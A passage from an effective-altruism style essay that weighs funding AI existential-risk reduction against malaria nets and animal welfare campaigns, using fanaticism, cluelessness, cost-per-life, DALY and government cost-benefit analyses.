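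Of the three, aversion to making no difference is the hardest to defend in someone who wants to help others. Suppose the future holds 10^16 lives, and we represent this aversion by squaring the chance of success. The expected gain from a $10,000 gift then falls from a million lives to a ten-thousandth of a life, far less than from nets. For a $1 billion gift, the same rule gives a million lives, against 250,000 for nets. The right cause would again depend on the size of each gift, though the people whose lives are at stake have no reason to care how the total is divided into gifts.

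Aversion to unknown odds is easier to sympathise with, since the odds that AI risk work will succeed are unknown. But this aversion is a response to ignorance, so it would matter less if we had a better estimate of the odds.

### How quickly do effects wash out?

Even a large effect on the next decade may fade until it makes no expected difference to the distant future. Tarsney (2022), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, tests whether this fading defeats the argument from numbers. There is good reason to think it might, since forecasts of politics and economics become less accurate over longer periods, and it is hard to find anyone in history who correctly predicted the effects of their choices even a few centuries later.

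Tarsney compares two ways to spend $1 million. Spending it on public health programmes would produce about 10,000 years of healthy life. Spending it on reducing existential risk would raise the chance that an intelligent civilisation still exists in a thousand years. After that, random events can cancel the benefit. A later catastrophe may destroy the civilisation that the money saved. Or, had humanity died out, another intelligent species might have evolved or arrived from elsewhere to fill the gap, in which case saving humanity mattered less. The higher the yearly rate of such events, the sooner the effect of the money fades.

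Tarsney assumes that the money has a very small effect, to make the case for longtermism harder. He reasons that if everyone on Earth worked only on survival for a thousand years, they could surely raise the chance of surviving those years by at least one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labor, so it raises the chance by 2 × 10^-14. The table shows the value of this risk reduction as a multiple of the public health benefit, both if people spread through space at a tenth of the speed of light and if they stay on Earth.

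| Average time between cancelling events | People settle space | People stay on Earth |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 0.0003 | 0.00001 |
| 10,000 years | 3.3 | 0.0001 |
| 100,000 years | 33,000 | 0.001 |
| 1 million years | 47 million | 0.01 |

With space settlement, the break-even rate is roughly the 1.3% per century that Thorstad started from, or one cancelling event in about 7,400 years. If people stay on Earth, such events must be rarer than once in 80 million years, which is a demanding condition. The thresholds differ so much because settlement brings cubic growth, so an effect that lasts ten times longer can be worth ten thousand times as much.

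The Earthbound result depends heavily on how small an effect Tarsney assumes. Greaves and MacAskill's figures for AI imply that $1 million lowers the risk by 10^-8, half a million times more than he assumes. If that were also the gain in the chance of surviving the next thousand years, risk reduction would come out ahead even if humanity stayed on Earth, provided that cancelling events happened less often than about once every 170 years. Later risks would make the true gain smaller. Washing out is therefore a serious threat to causes that barely change the odds of survival, but a much weaker one to a cause that changes them as much as Greaves and MacAskill suppose.

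Tarsney then allows for uncertainty about the model. Suppose there is a one in 1,000 chance that people will settle space and, if they do, a one in 1,000 chance that cancelling events are as rare as once in a million years. Risk reduction is then worth at least 47 times as much as public health. But nearly all of that value comes from the case where the money makes the difference and both unlikely assumptions are true. The probability of that case is about 2 × 10^-20, well below even Monton's threshold. Tarsney acknowledges this and concludes that the case for longtermism is robust for people who maximise expected value, but may rest on fanaticism for those who are pessimistic about the facts. On more optimistic views, the probabilities could be above one in 100 million.

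Tarsney also infers from the model that reducing existential risk probably has more lasting effects than trying to improve institutions or values, because reforms are easier to undo than survival or extinction.

### When the sign of the effect is unknown

Tarsney assumes that a donor can put a precise probability on everything that matters, and that the gift improves the odds of survival. Critics who accept that effects can last a million years may still deny that we know whether they will be good.

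This problem, cluelessness, is more troubling for some effects than for others. Holding a door open for a stranger may change when the stranger's children are conceived, and so who is alive in 500 years. But we have no more reason to expect the change to produce a tyrant than a great scientist, so it seems fair to let the possibilities cancel out. In her 2016 paper *Cluelessness*, Greaves distinguished such cases from those where we have real but conflicting reasons to expect good and bad effects. Saving children from malaria may enrich a country or strain its resources. Research that makes AI systems follow instructions better may prevent a catastrophe, but it also makes the systems more profitable and may bring more dangerous ones sooner. We can't assume that such reasons balance exactly.

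In *Maximal Cluelessness*, Mogensen argues that a reasonable person in this position should have a range of probabilities instead of a single one. Mogensen combines this with a permissive rule, on which an option is acceptable unless some alternative has a higher expected value on every probability in the range. Suppose a donor thinks that $10,000 of AI risk work could change the chance of survival by anything from minus one to plus three parts in ten billion. With 10^14 future lives, the expected effect ranges from 10,000 lives lost to 30,000 saved. The work is better than nets that save 2.5 lives on some of these probabilities and worse on others, so the donor may choose either.

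This doesn't favor bed nets, because their indirect effects on the far future are just as hard to predict. Mogensen's main example is the choice between the Against Malaria Foundation and the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to seriously ill children. If the far future counts in full, the rule no longer requires a donor to prefer the nets. Many readers will take this as a reason to reject one of the premises, but it isn't obvious which. Insisting on a single best guess would restore a ranking, but the ranking would then depend on a number that nobody can justify.

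More recent work on *unawareness* adds to the difficulty. Anthony DiGiovanni's essays on *The Challenge of Unawareness for Impartial Altruist Action Guidance* (2025) start from the fact that we haven't thought of many of the possible consequences of our actions. We can't assign probabilities to consequences we have never considered, and DiGiovanni argues that we have no good reason to assume they cancel out. History offers some support for this concern. Tarsney notes that the existential risks that worry people most today were mostly unimaginable a century ago. A donor in 1926 who wanted to protect humanity could not have accounted for AI or engineered pandemics.

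Defenders of AI risk work reply that the effects of survival, unlike most effects, don't fade, and that people who survive can correct their ancestors' mistakes. This is a good reason to think success would matter for a very long time, but it doesn't show that a given project makes success more likely. If the project backfires, the harm is just as permanent, so persistence increases both the possible benefit and the possible harm, and the donor still doesn't know which is more likely.

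Some of the ways AI risk work might backfire can be investigated, however. A safety technique might speed up the release of more powerful systems, or a treaty might drive development into secret, but both questions concern the next few years. A donor can look for projects with few such side effects, and may reasonably estimate that a project's overall effect falls in a range that is mostly, or even entirely, positive. The critics' best reply is that this range includes only the side effects somebody has thought of.

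Another response, which Sylvester Kollin and colleagues develop in *Bracketing Cluelessness* (2025), is to ignore the effects we are clueless about. A donor with no idea how bed nets will affect the year 3000 can set those effects aside and count the children the nets save from malaria. A donor to AI risk work would likewise set aside the enormous future populations but still count the danger to people alive today. That donor still needs some reason to think the work lowers the danger, because it could instead bring a catastrophe forward and kill people alive today.

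## Comparing AI risk work with other causes over the next few generations

An AI catastrophe could kill everyone alive, several billion people, so it still matters to a donor who sets the far future aside. But that donor can't favor AI risk work because of how many people might live in the far future. The work has to remove enough risk per dollar to compete with mosquito nets and hen welfare campaigns, and how much risk a dollar removes is the least certain number in the comparison.

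### Where the early estimates came from

The forecaster Eli Lifland made a rough comparison that ignores future people. 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, had guessed that another $100 million a year could cut AI risk by 1%. Lifland supposed that the spending would last 30 years, read the 1% as a share of the existing risk, and used Ord's estimate that this risk is 10%. With eight billion people at stake, the cost per life is

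**(30 × $100 million) / (8 billion × 0.1 × 0.01) = $375**

Lifland compared this with $4,500 per life for the best global health charities and about $450, in human terms, for animal campaigns. The inputs were so rough that Lifland treated even a hundredfold difference as inconclusive, and concluded that a donor may have to care about future people to put existential risk far ahead of other causes. Lifland also wasn't sure what 80,000 Hours meant by 1%. If it meant a full percentage point, the cost per life falls to $37.50.

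A participant in a separate forum discussion reached a similar figure, $325 per life, from an assumption meant to be pessimistic: that lowering the risk by one percentage point would cost $26 billion, as much as the Manhattan Project in today's money. The participant was replying to someone who had estimated about $9,000 per life and admitted that every such estimate has to rely partly on a hunch.

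Sempere (2026) explains in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* that no trial can replace the hunch, because researchers would need several copies of the world, some with the project and some without. Sempere instead starts from the whole field of AI safety, and guesses that it has lowered the risk by between 0.01 and 2 percentage points. Between 300 and 10,000 people did this work, for three to seven years each, at $70,000 to $150,000 a year. On these figures, lowering the risk by one basis point (0.01 percentage points) costs between $1.8 million and $1.25 billion, with a median of about $27 million.

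| Estimate | Basis points removed per $1 billion | Source of the key number |
|---|---|---|
| Greaves and MacAskill | 0.1 | A supposition about careful spending |
| $9,000 per life | 0.14 | Partly a hunch |
| Lifland | 3.3 | 80,000 Hours' guess |
| Manhattan Project comparison | 3.8 | A deliberately pessimistic assumption |
| Sempere | 0.8 to 560 | A guess about what the field has achieved |

The highest figure is 5,600 times the lowest. Lifland's estimate and the Manhattan Project comparison nearly agree, but neither is based on evidence about what past spending achieved, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right. Sempere's range also leaves out the possibility that the field has done more harm than good, for example by convincing ambitious people that AI would be powerful and worth building.

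Some numbers that look like cost estimates are the prices people would be willing to pay. Lifland's range of $125 to $1,250 per life for existential risk work in general came from a proposal to fund projects that reduce existential risk by a basis point (0.01 percentage points) for $100 million to $1 billion. As one commenter objected, the proposal doesn't show that any such projects exist. Sempere gives the example of a good pair of headphones, which someone might value at $6,000 regardless of what the shop charges.

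### Current estimates of the risk

Lifland's calculation also depends on how large the risk is. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, who have excellent records on ordinary forecasting questions, gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while experts gave 3%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for extinction or an equally permanent and severe loss of power. In February 2026, 59 attendees of a summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk gave a median of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause.

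The next table repeats Lifland's calculation with each estimate, still assuming that $3 billion removes a hundredth of the risk and that a catastrophe kills everyone.

| Who made the estimate | Risk | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.38% | $9,900 |
| Experts, 2022 | 3% | $1,250 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | 5% | $750 |
| Ord | 10% | $375 |
| Summit attendees, 2026 | 25% | $150 |

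These estimates don't form a trend, because the question changed from one source to the next and some groups had chosen their work because they were worried about AI. Before a public event on the subject at Harvard, the audience gave a median estimate of about 50%. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, who puts the risk of extinction at about 50%. It also cites Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who reportedly puts it at 70% within three years if governments neither regulate AI nor coordinate a slowdown.

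In September 2026, Anthropic's head of alignment science put the risk at over 10% within a decade. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, rightly objects that such numbers have no data behind them and make a personal opinion look scientific. But the donor doesn't need a precise figure. On Lifland's assumptions, AI risk work saves a life for less than nets do (currently $5,500) whenever the risk is above about 0.7%. Only the superforecasters' estimate in the table is lower than that, and they made it before ChatGPT was released.

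But a high estimate of the danger can mislead in two other ways. If the danger is great because nobody knows how to control advanced AI, $3 billion may remove much less than a hundredth of it. The estimate may also include permanent disasters that don't kill everyone. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, guesses that a takeover by AI would kill about half of the people now alive, on average, and has a one in four chance of leading to extinction. If Ord's 10% were entirely a risk of takeover, Greenblatt's guess would double Lifland's cost per life to $750.

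### More money and less from each dollar

AI safety gets far more money now than it did when Greaves and MacAskill knew of one major foundation funding it, at under $30 million a year. The funders in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) gave about $570 million in 2025, and the bulletin's figures for 2026 add up to about $1.9 billion. Both totals count some grants twice. More than half of the 2026 total is the $1 billion that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has set aside for catastrophic risks in general.

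This growth matters because donors usually fund a field's best projects first. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours suggested that lowering existential risk by one percentage point might cost $10 billion, which would save present lives about 20 times as cheaply as the top global health charities. The next percentage point might cost over $100 billion, which would reduce the advantage to less than twofold. Todd guessed that after tens or hundreds of billions of dollars in spending, each extra dollar would achieve 10 to 100 times less than a dollar from the first billion did.

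Each extra dollar spent on AI safety might reduce risk by less as total spending grows. Hazem (2026), in *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?*, assumes that each doubling of all the research done so far cuts the remaining risk by 5%. If the risk is 10% and total spending is used as a proxy for research, the next billion dollars after the first $1 billion lowers the risk by 0.5 percentage points. After $10 billion of spending, another billion lowers it by about 0.07 percentage points, and after $100 billion, by only about 0.007.

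On this rule, AI risk work would still save present lives more cheaply than nets until the field had spent roughly $330 billion. If each doubling cut the risk by 0.5% instead of 5%, that threshold would fall to about $33 billion. Hazem took the 5% from a forum comment and acknowledges that nobody has measured it. So diminishing returns alone don't make AI risk work less cost-effective than nets at today's level of spending, but it might be if the work isn't very effective to begin with.

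Money may also grow faster than the supply of people who can use it well. The technology news site TNW reports a projection that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees hold about $370 billion for philanthropy, enough to give $37 billion a year across all causes. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026) models a scenario in which the money available for AI safety jumps from $0.4 billion in 2027 to $6.8 billion in 2028, when the field can responsibly use only $0.9 billion. In this scenario, about $20 billion has gone unused by the end of 2032.

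The funders on Manifund's list already expect to give twice as much in 2026 as Chuzeville thinks the field can use in 2028, though Chuzeville defines AI safety more narrowly than Manifund. Either the field can use more than the model allows, or some of the money is already going to weak projects. Attendees at the 2026 summit broadly agreed that AI safety is short of talented people, not money. If so, an extra dollar may only pay for something another funder would have covered. A donor can partly avoid this by looking for work the large funders can't or won't support.

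### How many lives have to count

Nobody knows how much risk $1 billion of AI risk work removes, but for each possible answer we can calculate how many lives would have to be at stake for the work to match malaria nets. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimates in *Our Top Charities* (2025) that nets save a life for $5,500, more than the $4,000 that Greaves and MacAskill used. A billion dollars spent on nets therefore saves about 182,000 people. If the same amount spent on AI risk work removes one basis point of risk, matching this requires 182,000/0.0001, or about 1.8 billion, lives at stake.

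| Risk removed by $1 billion | Lives that must be at stake | Whose lives would be enough |
|---|---|---|
| 10 basis points | 180 million | About one in 45 people now alive |
| 1 basis point | 1.8 billion | Fewer than a quarter of people now alive |
| 0.1 basis points | 18 billion | Everyone now alive and about 75 years of births |
| 0.01 basis points | 180 billion | Everyone now alive and about 1,300 years of births |

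The last column assumes that the current rate of about 132 million births a year continues. The total in the bottom row may never be reached if birth rates stay low, since the low-fertility projection by Spears and colleagues has only 26 billion births still to come. A donor who counts only people now alive needs $1 billion to remove at least 0.22 basis points. Greaves and MacAskill assume about half that, and Kosonen uses the same figure.

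GiveWell has cheaper options than nets. It estimates that vitamin A supplements save a life for $3,500, preventive malaria medicine for $4,000, and cash incentives for childhood vaccination for $4,500. If vitamin A supplements replace nets in the comparison, the threshold for people now alive rises to 0.35 basis points. These averages cover grants from 2022 to 2024, and a very large donor might have to pay more per life saved.

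### Deaths that come decades later

Counting deaths exaggerates the benefit to people now alive, because by the time of a catastrophe decades from now, some of them will have died and the rest will be older, with fewer years left to lose. As a rough model, suppose people now alive have between zero and 80 years left, spread evenly. The average is then 40 years, the figure Bostrom used for sudden extinction. Suppose also that a child saved by a net gains 58 years, as Hazem assumes.

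| When the catastrophe would happen | Average years lost per person now alive | Basis points that $1 billion must remove to match nets |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 40 | 0.3 |
| In 10 years | 31 | 0.4 |
| In 30 years | 16 | 0.8 |
| In 50 years | 6 | 2.3 |

The correction is large if the danger is half a century away, but modest if it is close. At the 2026 summit, the median respondent gave a 50% chance that by 2033 AI would be able to do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. If a catastrophe came soon after 2033, people now alive would lose about three-quarters as much as they would in a catastrophe today.

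Hazem argues that short timelines also make nets less valuable. A child saved from malaria may die in an AI catastrophe a few years later, or advanced AI may eliminate malaria and make the donation unnecessary. On this basis, Hazem values a donation to GiveWell's charities at about 74% of its face value. But the second argument doesn't apply to nets bought today, because they prevent deaths in the next few years, and a cure in 2033 can't help a child who died in 2027. If AI goes well, a child who survives until advanced AI arrives may gain far more than 58 years.

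The first argument does apply, but it changes the result less. If there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone in ten years, the child can expect to lose about five of the 58 years. (Hazem later warned that the post misattributes two forecasts and may contain other mistakes, so its exact results deserve little weight.)

### Duffy's comparison over the next 120 to 180 years

In 2023, Laura Duffy of Rethink Priorities made a much more detailed comparison to test what she calls the common-sense case for reducing existential risk. This case assumes that the next few generations matter as much as we do and that population and quality of life stay close to today's levels. It doesn't rely on space settlement, digital minds or the distant future.

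Duffy counts people for the next 120 to 180 years. The lower limit is about when she expects her own grandchildren to die, and the upper limit extends to her great-great-grandchildren. She gives no weight to later people, and she also leaves out animals when she works out the value of preventing a catastrophe.

She then considers twelve scenarios for a $100 million project. Each specifies the chance that the project has any effect, the chance that the effect is good, the size of the benefit, and the size of the harm if the project backfires. The harm never exceeds the potential benefit. Duffy considers three scenarios implausible because they combine very large risk reductions with other favorable assumptions or go far beyond what researchers in the field consider possible. The table shows the other nine.

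| Chance of any effect | Chance that an effect is good | Basis points removed per $1 billion if good | Expected basis points per $1 billion | DALYs averted per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 55% | 0.5 to 5 | 0.2 | 13 |
| 20% | 55% | 1 to 10 | 0.3 | 47 |
| 90% | 55% | 0.5 to 5 | 0.8 | 88 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.5 to 5 | 1.6 | 188 |
| 90% | 55% | 1 to 10 | 1.5 | 200 |
| 90% | 90% | 1 to 10 | 3.2 | 374 |
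| 90% | 55% | 5 to 15 | 3.5 | 422 |
| 20% | 55% | 50 to 150 | 6.9 | 806 |
| 90% | 90% | 5 to 15 | 7.2 | 844 |

A DALY, or disability-adjusted life year, is one year of healthy life lost to illness or early death. In Duffy's model, bed nets avert 19.1 DALYs per $1,000. That is more than AI risk work averts in the most cautious scenario, but in the other eight scenarios AI risk work averts about 2.5 to 44 times as many DALYs as nets do.

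Duffy reports that AI risk work or other work on existential risk needs to remove about 1.5 basis points of risk per $1 billion to be ten times as good as nets. She uses this high standard because the estimates are so uncertain, and treats two causes as competitive when neither is ten times as good as the other. In most of her scenarios, one expected basis point per $1 billion is worth about 117 DALYs per $1,000, so removing only 0.16 basis points per $1 billion is enough to match nets.

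The threshold may be even lower at GiveWell's current cost per life saved. If saving a child costs $5,500 and adds 58 years of life, nets avert about 10.5 DALYs per $1,000 through the lives they save, and AI risk work matches them at 0.09 basis points.

Animal campaigns are much stronger competitors. To make the comparison, Duffy uses welfare ranges, which measure how much better or worse an animal's life can get compared with a human's. In one set of estimates, based on earlier research at Rethink Priorities, a hen that can feel pleasure and pain has an average welfare range of 0.29. In the more sceptical set, the welfare range is between 0.01 and 0.04. Duffy gives hens roughly a 90% chance of being sentient in both sets.

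The shrimp projects raise the same question with less certainty, since Duffy gives shrimp only about a 40% chance of being sentient. One project would stun shrimp before slaughter, and the other, which is hypothetical, would reduce harmful ammonia in shrimp farm water. The last column below divides each result by 117 to show how much risk $1 billion would have to remove to do as well.

| Alternative | DALYs averted per $1,000, in human terms | Basis points needed to match it |
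|---|---|---|
| Malaria nets | 19.1 | 0.16 |
| Cage-free campaigns, Rethink Priorities' welfare ranges | 1,132 | 9.7 |
| Cage-free campaigns, low welfare ranges | 73 | 0.6 |
| Less ammonia on shrimp farms, Rethink Priorities' welfare ranges | 1,471 | 12.6 |
| Less ammonia on shrimp farms, low welfare ranges | 18.5 | 0.16 |
| Stunning shrimp, Rethink Priorities' welfare ranges | 38 | 0.3 |
| Stunning shrimp, low welfare ranges | 0.5 | 0.004 |

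With Rethink Priorities' welfare ranges, cage-free campaigns beat AI risk work in all nine scenarios. With the low welfare ranges, they beat it only in the two scenarios where the project has a 20% chance of any effect and removes at most 10 basis points of risk per $1 billion. At the 3.3 basis points implied by Lifland's figures, AI risk work would be about 20 times as good as nets. Compared with cage-free campaigns, it would be about five times as good on the low welfare ranges and a third as good on Rethink Priorities' ranges. A donor choosing between AI risk work and cage-free campaigns therefore learns at least as much from studying hens' welfare ranges as from refining the estimate of AI risk.

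Duffy calculates what follows from a given reduction in risk, but her study provides no evidence that any real project achieves it. She chose the reductions herself, guided by what researchers in the field thought plausible, and they were guessing too. Hazem's rule shows how much the comparison depends on the assumed reduction. If the field has spent $3 billion and the risk is 10%, the next billion removes about 21 basis points, three times as much as in the best of Duffy's nine scenarios and enough to beat even the shrimp project. At 0.5% per doubling, the next billion removes about two basis points, and cage-free campaigns win again on the higher welfare ranges.

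Several of Duffy's other choices favor work on existential risk. In every scenario, this work does more good than harm on average, and even the cautious scenarios give a single $100 million project a 20% chance of affecting humanity's survival. Other choices favor nets and animal campaigns, which she assumes have little chance of doing harm. She also leaves out diminishing returns for every cause, and doesn't model when a catastrophe would happen or how long a project keeps the risk down.

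### If the donor dislikes risk

Duffy repeats the comparison for donors who are averse to making no difference, to unknown odds or to the worst outcomes. Her results depend heavily on the chance that the project backfires. In the most cautious scenario, the project has an 80% chance of doing nothing, an 11% chance of lowering the risk and a 9% chance of raising it.

| What the donor wants to avoid | Projects whose effect, if any, is 90% likely to be good | Projects whose effect, if any, is 45% likely to be bad |
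|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 10 to 44 times as good as nets | 0.7 to 42 times as good as nets |
| Making no difference, or doing harm | Still worthwhile if the aversion is mild or moderate, but most lose their tenfold lead over nets | Worse than doing nothing, even if the aversion is slight |
| Unknown odds | Still highly valuable | Worthwhile if an effect is likely, but usually worse than doing nothing if an effect is unlikely and the aversion is strong |
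| The worst outcomes | More valuable compared with other causes | More valuable too, unless the donor also strongly dislikes unknown odds |

Duffy credits a project only if it actually prevents a catastrophe when she models aversion to making no difference. When she models aversion to unknown odds, she counts any reduction in the chance of a catastrophe, so reliable projects do much better on that row. Even for a donor averse to the worst outcomes, she finds cage-free campaigns competitive with most or all of the plausible projects, and nets competitive with several of them.

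Donors who dislike unknown odds or the risk of making no difference will also give less weight to some of the animal projects. A shrimp welfare project, for example, achieves nothing if shrimp feel nothing. These aversions count least against bed nets and cage-free campaigns.

Two commenters on Hazem's post think backfiring is a serious possibility, though a 45% chance may sound excessive for people trying to prevent a disaster. Michael Dickens believes much past safety research did harm by making AI easier to sell and so speeding up its development. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, argues that poor research is worse than useless because it distracts people and gives them false hope. Neither estimates the chance of backfiring, but a cautious donor has good reason to care more about that chance than about whether a project might reduce the risk by one basis point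 or five.

### Counting animals on both sides

A donor's reason for ignoring the far future affects how AI risk work compares with cage-free campaigns for hens. Someone who counts only people now alive, because nobody else exists yet, should apply the same test to animals. Farmed chickens live for between 40 days and two years, and farms usually go cage-free by housing the next flock differently, so nearly all the hens that benefit are not yet alive. On a strict version of this view, the campaigns would do almost no good. The comparison makes more sense for a donor who counts the next few generations of both species, or who ignores the far future because it is too hard to predict.

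The second problem is that human survival affects animals too. Duffy gives animals a lot of weight when she values cage-free campaigns but none when she values preventing a catastrophe. Extinction would end factory farming, and one commenter on her study estimates that farmed animals' suffering is 4.64 times as great as all human happiness. If that were right, keeping humanity alive would add more suffering than happiness as long as factory farming continued at its present scale. The same commenter estimates that the effect on farmed animals makes GiveWell's top charities about 9% less cost-effective, because the people they save will eat some meat. So a donor who gives hens enough weight to prefer cage-free campaigns can't assume that preventing extinction is good over the next 150 years without considering how long factory farming will last.

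## Weighing AI risk for people alive today

A government usually has to decide how much of its citizens' money to spend on keeping them alive, not whether to fund mosquito nets, hens or AI. Governments already make this decision for road safety and air pollution, using a method that gives no special weight to people who might live in a million years.

### What a government would pay

The method relies on the value of a statistical life, the amount a government treats as worth spending to prevent one expected death. Economists estimate it from small risks, by asking people what they would pay for a little more safety or by measuring how much extra employers pay for dangerous work. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a one in 10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8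 million, with a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply this method to disasters that would kill at least five billion people. They use Ord's estimates of the risk over the next hundred years, 10% from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics and 5% from full-scale nuclear war. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one such disaster in that time is 17%, or about 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. With fewer than nine billion people alive, each American would have at least a five in nine chance of dying in the disaster. The average American therefore has about a 1% risk of dying this way in the next ten years, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

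Shulman and Thornley propose a package of measures that would cost less than $400 billion over a decade. Most of the money would go to biosecurity, including vaccine prototypes, protective equipment and a network that checks wastewater for new pathogens. They assume the package would lower the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, about a twentieth of the total risk for the decade. The calculation then has three steps.

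1. Each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 American lives in expectation.
2. At $7 million per life, the bottom of the official range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
3. If the whole benefit arrives at the end of the decade, and the government discounts it at 7% a year, it is worth $646 billion today.

The package's benefits exceed its cost even if the government counts only Americans who are already alive, since they receive about 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion. Shulman and Thornley consider it more realistic that the package cuts the risk by 0.5 percentage points. With that cut, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

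The weakest part of the calculation is the assumed cut in risk. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a huge number of worlds like ours, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. This illustrates the assumption but isn't evidence for it. The result also depends on how the government values life. If it used $100,000 per year of healthy life, the benefit would be $412 billion, barely more than the cost. At $50,000, a threshold that American researchers often use for medical treatments, the benefit would be about $206 billion, less than the cost on the cautious assumptions. Shulman and Thornley consider that threshold outdated, and believe many of the individual measures would pass it anyway.

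Because AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the package, the package as a whole could pass even if all the AI money were wasted. But the AI portion also passes on its own. On the same cautious assumptions, removing one basis point of risk is worth about $65 billion to the United States, so $10 billion of AI risk work has to remove only about 0.15 basis points to justify its cost. Greaves and MacAskill's figures imply that it would remove one basis point.

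### Why the longtermist argument overshoots

Shulman and Thornley want governments to do much more about these risks, but they don't think a democratic government can use the longtermist argument to justify it. If it would be an overwhelming loss for future generations never to exist, a government should make extreme sacrifices today for even a tiny reduction in risk. It might pay scientists large salaries to give up slightly risky research, build underground colonies whose residents could never leave, and fund all this by raising taxes and cutting pensions, medical care and parks. A government that tried this would lose the support of most of its citizens.

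They also argue that longtermists would lose little by settling for ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Many of the best ways to protect the far future also save present lives cheaply, and further measures tend to reduce some of the same risk. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that it then causes an existential catastrophe. The total risk is 1%. Safer laboratories might halve the first chance and early detection might halve the second, so either measure alone would remove half a percentage point. Once early detection is in place, though, safer laboratories remove only a quarter of a point. The measures that only a longtermist would pay for would come last, when there is less risk left to remove.

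This is plausible for pandemics, but Shulman and Thornley have no measurements showing that the two policies would reduce existential risk by nearly the same amount. Their claim would fail for AI if the only reliable protection required a great sacrifice from people alive today, such as postponing the technology for several decades.

Shulman and Thornley admit one exception, refuges where a small group could survive a catastrophe and rebuild. Refuges would save few people alive today, so they do badly in an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. But governments can also count what citizens would pay to honor their moral commitments, and $5 a year from each American would come to $1.65 billion. Shulman and Thornley think longtermists should try to persuade people to care more about the future, but shouldn't press governments, even in private, to spend more than citizens are willing to pay.

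### How much should a society spend?

The economist Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, begins by comparing AI risk with the Covid-19 pandemic. The disease posed a mortality risk of about 0.3%, and the United States lost nearly 4% of its GDP as people cut back on economic activity to avoid it. Many experts think AI poses at least as large a risk over the next decade, which suggests that a similar sacrifice could be worthwhile. Jones grants that the analogy is limited, since the pandemic was fairly short and there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount.

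The value of a statistical life gives a more direct estimate. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the annual GDP per person of about $85,000. If the danger will come at some point in the next 10 to 20 years, a society might pay 5 to 10% of its income each year to remove it. But that is the price of removing the *whole* risk, and nobody knows how to do that at any price. Jones therefore includes the effectiveness of the spending:

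**safety spending / consumption = effectiveness × risk × value of life**

Effectiveness here means the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones thinks 0.01 is a plausible minimum. The risk is 1%, and a life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 years of average consumption. Multiplying 0.01 by 0.01 by 180 gives 1.8%, so safety spending should be at least 1.8% of what people consume.

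The full model allows for diminishing returns. In the baseline case, AI poses a 1% risk of extinction after ten years, and spending can remove at most half of that risk. Spending one year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk, and each further year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk that remained. Jones finds that society should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which would lower the total risk to 0.67%. The table shows how the result changes when one assumption changes.

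| Assumption | Best spending per year, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| The risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes four-fifths of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% |
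| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

More effective spending can lower the best total, because society removes most of the risk sooner. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with varying assumptions, including a risk from zero to 2%. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP. Spending at least 1% was worthwhile in 65% of the simulations, but in 33% the best amount was zero, usually because the risk was small and money did little to reduce it.

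These results give no weight to future people. When Jones adds one future generation, as large as the present population and with twice as much life ahead of each person, the value at stake triples but the best level of spending in the baseline case less than doubles. In the simulations, the average best level rises to 18.4% of GDP, and the share of simulations in which spending at least 1% is justified rises to 84%. If all 10^16 future lives counted in full, the same equation would put the best level above 95% of GDP. Shulman and Thornley have this kind of result in mind when they say the longtermist argument overshoots.

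However, Jones's baseline result seems to fail its own cost-benefit test. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person. It would reduce each person's risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life. The equation appears to count the risk reduction from ten years of spending but only one year of lost consumption.

If the cost covers all ten years and the other baseline assumptions stay the same, the best amount to spend is zero until the risk reaches about 2.4%. At a risk of 5%, it is about 8% of GDP. At Jones's baseline risk of 1%, counting just one future generation raises the best amount from zero to nearly 3% of GDP, so the case for spending may depend on future people. Most of the simulations would probably also give zero. The claim that most scenarios justify spending at least 1% of GDP therefore holds only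 if the risk is higher, or the spending more effective, than Jones assumes.

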